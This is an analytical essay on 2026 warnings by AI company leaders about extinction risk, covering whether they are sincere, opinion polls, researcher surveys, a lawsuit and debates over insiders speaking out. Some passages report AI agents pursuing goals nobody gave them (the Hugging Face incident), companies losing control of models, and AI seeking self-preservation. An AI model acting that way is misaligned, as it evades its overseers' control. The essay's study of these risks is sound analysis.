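Alexander's first argument was that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern AI, both began warning the public in 2023, and Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of researchers, most of them academics. Other people risked or gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. It is hard to see how a marketing department could have produced such costly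 signals.

This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It does not quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because that would require comparing them with company employees, and a list of famous worried people leaves out people who aren't. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until he began to campaign. Alexander does mention Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so having money at stake doesn't always lead people to warn of doom.

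Alexander's second argument was that the leaders held these fears before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as their number grew. He also hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert a catastrophic arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

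So Amodei did not invent his fear to sell Claude. But this doesn't explain why he published in September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The Hugging Face incident and the attention Coxon had drawn are both plausible reasons, but he could also have chosen a convenient time to state a sincere belief. Holding that belief for thirteen years also doesn't make it true. A sceptic could argue that someone who already feared superintelligence in 2013 would find signs of it in any new model.

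The third argument was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, because a company that tells customers, investors and voters that its product may kill them is inviting a ban. But companies sometimes follow bad plans, and the argument doesn't rule out a smaller claim about self-interest, which is that the leader stays ahead if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he wanted competitors to be allowed to talk to each other. A policy can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right, so it is more useful to ask who sets the limits and whether they bind the leader as tightly as everyone else.

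Alexander's evidence mostly shows that the speakers are sincere, but Huang claimed that the danger is not real. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence of what he believes but almost no evidence of what AI will do. Physicists on the Manhattan Project sincerely feared that Germany was ahead, and they were wrong. An insincere warning can also be true, as in Ding's model, where a company may publish a true warning mainly for the praise.

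The better evidence for the danger is what AI systems have already done. METR, an independent testing organisation, was able to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The incident supports the claim that current agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, though this falls far short of showing that AI could cause extinction. Hubinger offered his 10 percent as a personal estimate, and his posts contained no calculation that others could check. Amodei's forecast about hijacked computers is more useful because people will be able to check by September 2027 whether agents have become that capable.

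### Why the episode can't isolate an effect

The warnings competed for attention with a great deal of other AI news:

| September 2026 | Warnings | Other AI news |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 6th | Pachocki's essay | OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" |
| 8th | Coxon resigns | OpenAI announces a proof of a famous mathematical problem; Treasury Secretary Bessent rules out a pause |
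| 9th | Hubinger's estimate | |
| 11th | Altman's interview | |
| 12th | Amodei's essay | |

Someone who became more afraid of AI that week may have been reacting to Coxon, or to the news that a machine had solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Even a survey with fresh interviews every day could not separate the two, because both happened on the 8th. The Hugging Face incident also frightened some of the public directly, as well as prompting Amodei's warning, so public worry could have risen along with the warnings even if the warnings had persuaded nobody.

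The speakers also influenced one another. Altman shared Pachocki's essay, Hubinger replied to Coxon, and Amodei took his title from the employees' letter. It is hard to tell whether leaving his company made Coxon more or less credible than Hubinger and Amodei, who had stayed at theirs, because the three also differed in rank, wording and audience, and many people heard from all of them within days.

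The warnings' effect on the companies is just as hard to determine. OpenAI's partial pause came before the September warnings, so they did not cause it. Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, which suggests his support for Amodei was not simply a response to Coxon. Anthropic announced its evaluators four days after Coxon resigned, but it may have planned them earlier. Internal documents from before 8 September could settle this, as archives did for some decisions about the hydrogen bomb.

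### The warnings in court

The warnings' effect is easier to trace in one group, because it cited them. On 12 November, nonprofit organisations including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

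Suing five companies together partly answers the replacement argument. If only Anthropic had to stop, OpenAI could continue, but an order against all five would stop most of the leading American developers at once. The order would not bind developers in China, so the companies could still use the rival-state argument.

The leaders' statements are better evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger than that the danger is real, for the same reason that Coxon's sincerity doesn't prove him right. The statements still put the companies in an awkward position, because lawyers who play down the warnings support the people who called them marketing, and lawyers who stand by the warnings help the plaintiffs.

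The lawsuit also makes it riskier for executives to warn the public. Those who keep doing so after being quoted in a legal complaint will be easier to believe, because they have more to lose. But others may say less, and Coxon had already described executives who were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press.

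## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

The nonprofits that sued the AI companies quoted the warnings they relied on. Most people leave no record of what influenced them, so evidence about the wider public comes from opinion polls. These polls ask about AI in very different ways, and over about four months of 2026 the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction ranged from 27 to 73 percent, depending on the question.

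### Four questions about the end of humanity

Many Americans were worried about AI long before Amodei's September essay. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 63 percent thought it was likely to get beyond human control. The magazine The Argument got a much lower figure the following summer (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Public First began a poll for Politico the day after Amodei's essay, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the results. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the highest figure.

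| Date | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

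The differences in the table are much more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from fear halving by the summer and then nearly tripling by the end of September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. The same person might call the risk moderate, since Politico's question did not define the word with a number.

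People also don't always mean these answers as forecasts. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, while Evan Hubinger, whose estimate alarmed many people that month, had put the chance at more than 10 percent. Some of those respondents probably meant only that AI frightens them.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

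If the warnings and justifications of AI leaders had affected everyone in the same way, conservatives' views would have changed too. Politics probably explains some of the difference. Trump invited technology leaders to dinner at the White House and dismissed the warnings about extinction, which gave liberals a reason to distrust AI and conservatives a reason to worry less about it. The group of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed since 2023.

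The size of the political gap also depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll conducted on 18 to 21 September. But in the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the two groups were equally likely to call that risk almost certain.

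In September, Quinnipiac repeated its March question about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The results had changed little, with 53 percent expecting more harm and 34 percent more good. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March, 57 percent said AI's downsides outweigh its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. So Americans already had a low opinion of AI, and the September warnings don't seem to have lowered it much further. But the warnings were about extinction, and a person can become more afraid of that without expecting more harm from AI in everyday life.

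YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, reported growing worry in Britain too. American party politics is less likely to explain the increase there.

### Sharing the warning but not trusting the speaker

Quinnipiac also found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29 percent answered "not so much" and 45 percent "none"), while 21 percent had some trust and 3 percent had a lot. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival.

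These two groups must overlap a good deal. Even if every person who wasn't concerned about survival distrusted the leaders, the overlap would still be at least

73 + 74 − 100 = 47 percent of adults.

At least 64 percent of the people who distrust AI leaders share the fear those leaders have expressed. Distrust may still reduce concern somewhat, but testing this would require comparing how concerned people are when they trust the leaders and when they don't.

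The Politico poll included a more direct question about whether the warnings are sincere. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

People can think the leaders of major AI companies are sincere and still distrust them, just as a passenger may believe a driver who says the brakes are failing but trust the driver less for continuing to speed. If about half the public thinks the leaders are sincere and 74 percent distrust them, a quarter or more must hold both views. This estimate is rough because it combines two polls with different samples. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, asks about the leaders "in general", so it does not separate doubts about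 their honesty from doubts about their judgement.

People can agree with a warning without trusting the person who gives it. They may already have had the fear from another source, as the October 2025 poll suggests many did. They may also believe a company's warning about its own product because the admission seems to hurt the company, just as they would believe a tobacco executive who said that cigarettes kill. Distrust may itself add to the fear, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people one doesn't trust. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

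If distrust does add to the fear, the better-hands argument will reassure few people. It depends on the listener thinking that the builder's hands are better, and only 24 percent have even some trust in the builders. Someone who fears the technology and distrusts its makers would more naturally want an outsider to check them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this. The support did not come only from frightened people, since at least 44 percent of those who were not concerned about survival must have agreed.

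It is less clear that people distrust AI leaders because of what those leaders have said or done. In a poll that Tech Oversight (2026) published in January, 26 percent had a favourable opinion of Sam Altman, 30 percent had an unfavourable one and 44 percent had no opinion. Only 18 percent had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg. Altman became more prominent during the year, but many of the people who told Quinnipiac in September that they distrusted "the leaders of AI companies" probably knew little about any of them. They may have been judging rich technology companies in general rather than executives who warn about AI while building it.

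### Slowing down, stopping and beating China

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer.

Support for stopping seems higher in the Politico poll, where people who want a slower pace had to choose between pausing and continuing. In it, 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. When pollsters offer slowing down as a separate answer, it is the most popular one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, though most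 worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

The rival-state argument does not seem to have persuaded most of the public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), published by the organisation that ran the poll, also lists human control and protecting workers as the public's top priorities.

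Respondents to that poll could call every goal important, so they didn't have to choose between controlling AI and staying ahead of China. Politico also didn't tell respondents whether China would pause too. Some of the 48 percent might change their minds if China would not. Similarly, many Americans in 1950 supported building the hydrogen bomb while hoping for a treaty.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) came closer to asking about this choice in a survey of 111 people who work on national security. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST also asked how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped pushing for American leadership in AI. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the risk had already reached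 or passed their limit. The exact figure is uncertain with so few participants, but these are people who might be expected to find the rival-state argument persuasive. They answered before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models, so those incidents can't explain their concern.

### Worried people with other priorities

In Jain's poll, voters who thought human extinction was likely were only slightly more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority. Although 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2 percent who thought it was likely and did name AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in eighteen named AI.

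Fatalism could explain this, since people who think a disaster is unstoppable have little reason to vote on it. But they may also expect it to come much later than immediate concerns such as rent, or not believe their own answer strongly enough to act on it. The poll supports none of these explanations over the others. SmarterArticles points to a similar gap in behaviour in the October 2025 survey, where 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is consistent with fearing AI, because a dangerous industry can make a useful product, and one person who gives up a chatbot does nothing to prevent extinction.

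### What AI researchers say

Researchers know more about AI than the public does, but their answers also depend on the question. AI Impacts, which runs Katja Grace's surveys, questioned researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander reports that over half of the 1,580 participants in 2024 gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently take away nearly all its power, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

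*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents in the 2023 round put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. The apparent rise in one year could come entirely from people who answered exactly 10 percent, a popular round number, because one figure includes them and the other counts only higher answers.

A second large survey seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 people who had written AI papers. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation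 (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent).

Both results can be true, because a researcher may see a one in ten chance of extinction some day and still worry more about fake videos that are already spreading. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. This is a reasonable concern, since people who had never thought about the question still had to give a number. But O'Donovan's question has the opposite problem, because it misses anyone whose second-biggest worry is extinction.

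Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 round at similar rates. This eases the concern, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. O'Donovan's survey, with a response rate of 7.6 percent, has the same weakness.

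Researchers can fear AI and still be enthusiastic about it. In O'Donovan's survey, 87 percent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in 2023. The paper also cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. For people with this view, AI's benefits may be a real reason to continue developing it and not just an excuse.

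O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, a belief close to the replacement argument. Of the researchers, 51 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent to 1 percent), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The belief seems to go with a wish for speed more often than for caution, perhaps because it makes speed seem harmless, or because people who are keen on AGI like to think it is inevitable.

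All of these answers are from 2024 or earlier. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### Familiarity and industry ties

Field surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagree. He asked how well they knew ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek things like self-preservation. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. People who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15 percent thought we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent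 of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. That may be right, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship, which also paid for the survey, and these researchers could account for part of the correlation.

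He also compared professions. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
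| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry seem slightly less worried than academics in the first and third rows and slightly more cautious in the other two, but the groups are so small that a gap of 0.3 points could easily arise by chance. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh and every average for industry is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that about 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered.

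In O'Donovan's much larger sample, industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which hints that they are less worried themselves. But this is an opinion about other people's fears, and the paper does not report a difference between the sectors in how many researchers named existential risk. Most industry researchers also don't work at frontier AI companies, and the views of someone who builds fraud detection for a bank may differ from those of an Anthropic founder.

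The surveys therefore don't show whether working for a frontier company raises or lowers a person's estimate of the danger. Alexander's 2024 figures give no separate number for company staff. Even a clear difference might only reflect who takes such jobs, since none of these surveys tracked the same people before and after they joined an AI company.

### Why the polls can't show what a justification did

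The public polls have a similar problem with cause and effect. Public First polled people only after the September warnings. Comparing its results with an August poll that used the same wording would have shown whether fear rose, but not why, because there was so much other AI news.

Such a poll would be even weaker evidence about the effect of justifications, because most people who heard that rivals would build AI anyway heard it together with a warning. The warning may have raised their fear and the justification lowered it by the same amount. Politico came closest to the subject when it asked whether AI leaders believe their own warnings, but it didn't ask whether people accept the leaders' reasons for continuing. Someone who answered that the leaders are sincere may have accepted the replacement argument, or may think the leaders are sincere but doing something terrible.

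## Arguments over whether participants should say what they believe

People can judge a developer's reasons for joining a race only if the developer states them. Since 2023, critics have asked AI companies and their employees to say openly what they think of the race. Some safety researchers inside the companies reply that speaking out would achieve little or make them lose the influence they joined to get.

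The two sides often talk past each other, because a participant can disclose four different things:

| What the participant discloses | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a catastrophe | Amodei's 10 to 25 percent | Why the speaker is building anyway |
| The reason for taking part | Anthropic's claim in 2023 that safety research needs frontier systems | What would make the reason lapse |
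| The condition for stopping | OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safer rival | Whether the speaker would rather everyone stopped now |
| The policy the speaker would prefer | Hassabis's support for a pause that every company and country joined | What the speaker will do if nobody adopts it |

Officials can learn little about what to do from a risk estimate alone. A senator who hears a company head estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe could decide to stop the company or to help it beat a less careful rival. Some critics therefore see a huge difference between a company that says the risk is high and one that asks the government to shut down every AI company, including itself.

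### What critics asked the companies to publish

In 2023, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposed a model statement for companies that fear their own technology. It argued that building AGI without knowing how to control it is a very bad idea, but accepted that some reasons could make doing so more sensible, including the better-hands, access and rival-state arguments. It said a company with such a reason should explain it to the public and officials, and say that it will stop if the reason no longer holds.

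In the model statement, the company admits that AGI "is very dangerous and could cause human extinction" and says it wishes it did not have to build AGI. The statement leaves a blank for the "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make the company strongly consider stopping.

The condition under which a participant would leave is the hardest part of the statement to fill in and probably the most useful. At Los Alamos, work continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed. Publishing such a condition would have made that change harder to overlook, though it would not have forced anyone to leave.

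One reader replied that OpenAI had already published its reasons for building AGI, though not what would make it stop. The same reader doubted that companies wish they didn't have to build it. This objection to the wording is fair, because a company that sincerely believes the benefits outweigh the danger would be lying if it signed the model statement. Another reader suggested a less demanding version, in which each company keeps a page on its website with its estimate of the risk. An optimistic page would be acceptable, because outsiders could see exactly where they disagreed with the company.

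Readers also argued about how much speaking openly would hurt a company. One expected OpenAI to lose a great deal of business and attract regulators' attention if it gave a 10 percent chance that its AGI would kill over a billion people while Meta called such fears scaremongering. Another answered that Amodei had already mentioned 25 percent in public, with no visible loss to Anthropic. Anthropic has since put the danger in its share prospectus and still expects investors to buy. This supports the second reader, although nobody can count the customers who quietly went elsewhere.

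*Request to AGI organizations*, also from 2023, asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to state their policy preferences by each publishing its view of a pause, including its doubts. The open letter that Musk signed that March had called for a six-month pause, and a week later Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite one. None of the three companies had responded to either call, though seven DeepMind researchers had signed the letter. Apparently nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic had signed it. A company could also make a conditional offer, such as a promise to pause if a named competitor accepted certain terms. A company that thought silence would help private negotiations was asked to say so and give a date for its next update.

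Some people who wanted more openness still thought it was wrong to ask companies to say what they believed. They expected companies to write whatever would reassure their investors and then feel bound to defend it. They preferred to ask when a company would pause even if its rivals kept racing. The worry that companies would feel bound by their statements was reasonable, but it doesn't fit Amodei's reversal on a slowdown in 2026.

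### What officials make of silence

Nate Soares, who leads the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for plain speaking in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published on the institute's website. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest statement any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years.

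Soares also thinks that timid proposals make people suspicious. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California safety bill, to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction. The final bill mostly required annual safety reports, and he thought politicians took it for routine industry regulation. He argued that asking for annual reports would look "fishy" if the bill's supporters believed everyone might die. A friend who helped write the bill instead concluded from its veto that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares admitted that the veto fitted both views.

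His other evidence was the reception of his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly and one with qualifications. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. A reader may praise a book for raising an important issue without supporting the ban it recommends.

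A stronger claim is that participants mislead people by staying silent about their beliefs. If safety researchers talk cheerfully about their work and never mention that they would rather the race stopped, officials may infer that the researchers think the race is fine. People who brief politicians report that some politicians ask whether the experts support stopping, and suspect that experts who mention only "risks" want more money for their projects. These reports come from private meetings, so outsiders can't check them.

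How much an official should infer from silence depends on how freely people speak. Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that a researcher does or does not want the race to stop, and the researcher says nothing about it. If a share *s* of those who want it to stop would say so, the chance that this researcher wants it to stop is

(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

Silence cuts the chance from 50 percent to 9 percent if nine in ten would speak up, but only to 47 percent if one in ten would. Silence misleads officials mainly when they overestimate how freely employees can talk. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has argued that listeners should always assume that someone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. That assumption would correct the overestimate, but officials would then learn almost nothing from the people who know the systems best.

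Participants don't always answer fully even when asked directly. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". A commenter who recounts the exchange below a post by Leahy and Gabe calls Altman's response a lie of omission. But Blumenthal had brought up jobs himself, and he already knew of Altman's blunter statement.

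Concern about China also holds officials back, not just ignorance of what insiders think. Asked in 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Bessent gave the same reason in September 2026, six weeks after more than 1,100 employees had signed their letter. An official who believes every warning can still refuse to slow down if the rival-state argument seems strong enough. Franker warnings would not change this official's mind without some evidence that China would cooperate.

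### Whether backing a second-best policy is dishonest

Leahy and Gabe, who want all progress towards AGI to stop, said they had met many people who privately agreed with them but thought a stop infeasible. These people publicly supported milder measures, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, and didn't say they wanted a stop because they wished to seem reasonable. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, whatever the intention, because it predictably misleads people. They said it also made their own work harder, because politicians told them that most safety experts disagreed with them.

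The best reply is an analogy to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. The campaign becomes dishonest only if the person denies wanting $20. By this standard, someone who prefers a stop can honestly support a scaling policy, but it would be deceptive for them to call the policy sufficient or a stop extreme. They also lose nothing by mentioning a stop in a private meeting with an official who asks.

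Another reader asked whether most people at the companies and their funders believed that AGI progress should stop. If they don't, requiring everyone to admit to wanting a stop will make honest disagreement look like concealment. One OpenAI employee did disagree when campaigners asked employees in 2025 to say publicly that they preferred a ban. The employee answered that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. The employee opposed a pause and felt good about speeding up the work.

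The campaigners also wanted their community to be deeply sceptical of people who join AI companies without speaking out. A critic called this a threat. Others feared that pressure to speak would eventually become pressure to exaggerate. An employee's statement is useful to officials because the employee could have said something else. If employees were punished for giving the wrong answer, their statements would no longer be the useful evidence that the norm was meant to produce. The campaigners replied that they were free to decide whom to admire. That is true, but it doesn't make statements intended to win their admiration more reliable.

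Holden Karnofsky answered a milder version of the request in *We're Not Ready*, a post from 2023. People had told him it would help if he said whether he favoured a pause. He wrote that powerful AI could come soon and that the world was not ready for it. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The coin-jar experiment suggests that, despite this disclosure, readers will discount his view too little.

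### Reasons to stay quiet

The DeepMind researcher gave the fullest defence of not speaking out publicly. The researcher argued that most safety researchers have no public profile, so a statement in favour of a ban would usually go unnoticed. If people did notice, it could embarrass the company, and senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. The researcher thought an internal memo would do more to change a company's culture and carry less risk.

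A former OpenAI employee who once favored working quietly inside a company later concluded that doing so may just strengthen the taboo against speaking publicly. The employee remembered a vague fear of speaking out at OpenAI, even during a period of being roughly indifferent about leaving. An Anthropic employee, by contrast, had often told colleagues that a global moratorium would be an improvement and faced few social consequences. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic after his public warning in September. The consequences of speaking out seem to vary a lot between companies and between people, so an employee who has never done it may be overestimating them.

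The second objection is that a ban is politically infeasible, and that experts should save their credibility for measures with a better chance. But a researcher can say both that a worldwide stop would be better than the race and that it probably won't happen. Supporters of openness add that officials would make better decisions, even without a ban, if they understood how worried the experts were. The DeepMind researcher doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when people as famous as Geoffrey Hinton already had, and would have been shocked if more than 50 employees called for everyone to stop. Over twenty times as many signed the letter of July 2026, but it asked only for the means to slow down, so the doubt about a call to stop has not been properly tested.

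Timing was a related worry. One safety researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter thought by 2025 that it had been premature, because a later pause could use better evidence of danger and AI systems that help with safety research, while calling for one too early might use up the public's patience. The usual answer was to separate a lasting judgement about the risk from a demand for action. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, for example, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but set no date for action. People who brief politicians still find it useful.

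Others worry that a published figure for the chance that AI kills everyone may look more scientific than it is, since nobody can calculate that chance. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggested that experts who argue over 25 or 90 percent forget that they may agree on what to do. A simple calculation supports him when both estimates are high. Suppose a delay would cut the risk by a fifth. It would remove 5 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and 18 points for someone who puts it at 90, so both should accept any delay that sacrifices less than 5 percent of what is at stake. But for someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, the delay would remove only 0.02 points, so a rough figure is still worth giving.

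Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, was sceptical that disputes over numbers made people sound timid. Commenters noted that a bigger obstacle to conveying alarm is that many worried people work at AI companies. Soares suggested that such a person could honestly say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that all the companies should ideally shut down, but "I'm trying to build it anyway because I think I'll do it better". This gives a reason and a preferred policy without any number. Soares thought saying this would be courageous, even if building the technology was perhaps a bit cowardly.

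Frank warnings might also make the public fatalistic, although Jain's poll could not show whether fatalism is why so few worried voters made AI a priority. An expert who also says what should happen next is less likely to cause fatalism than one who gives only a probability, though nobody has tested this with warnings about AI.

The legal risk of speaking openly has become a more serious concern since November, when the nonprofits' lawsuit quoted company leaders against their own firms. But silence also carries legal risk. Investors can sue over dangers that a prospectus leaves out, and California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, forbids the largest developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That law lets an executive who privately expects a disaster stay quiet, but the company takes a risk if it publishes something reassuring.

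Finally, openness could alert rivals. In Ding's model, competitors learn from a true warning that the company is ahead, which can make them speed up. This is a good reason to report a newly discovered capability confidentially, but a weak argument against the four disclosures, since a company can give its estimate, reasons and preferred policy without revealing how far its research has got. The exception is the condition for stopping, because rivals will learn something when the company announces that it has met that condition.

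### Signals that cost more than words

What participants say carries little weight compared with what they are building. Some critics therefore want a leading company to close and announce that it could not make its technology safe. They doubt that officials would ignore such an announcement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Other companies could also no longer use the excuse that nobody ever stops.

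One objection to closing is that the most careful company would no longer do safety research. The critics answer that it could instead spend all its remaining money on safety and on persuading others to stop. That would send a strong signal and preserve some of the research, but its engineers could take what they know to competitors. By the test for entering a race, closing makes sense only if the warning and the slower race together reduce risk more than the company does by perhaps keeping a worse rival out of the lead.

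Outsiders might also misread a shutdown. If a smaller company closed, many people would assume that it had run out of money and was using principle as an excuse. A shutdown by OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder to dismiss, but both have been preparing to sell shares, which people who thought closing was right would be very unlikely to do.

Critics have also listed signals a company could send without shutting down. It could support a law that hurts its business and that it previously opposed, publish an account of an accident before outsiders discover it, or give up its right to approve what evaluators publish. Each is easier than a shutdown and more convincing than an essay. But a company could do all three while still racing, so they are better evidence of honesty than of a wish to stop.

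A company that offers to pause if others do gives up nothing until they accept, so the offer is weak evidence of what the company believes. But it lets a company that fears being the only one to stop say what it would do. Whether such offers can lead to a pause depends on their conditions. If each of five companies will pause only if the other four do, one refusal keeps them all going. If three of them would each pause with any two others, and a fourth would pause with any three, the first three can stop together and the fourth will then join them, even if the fifth continues.

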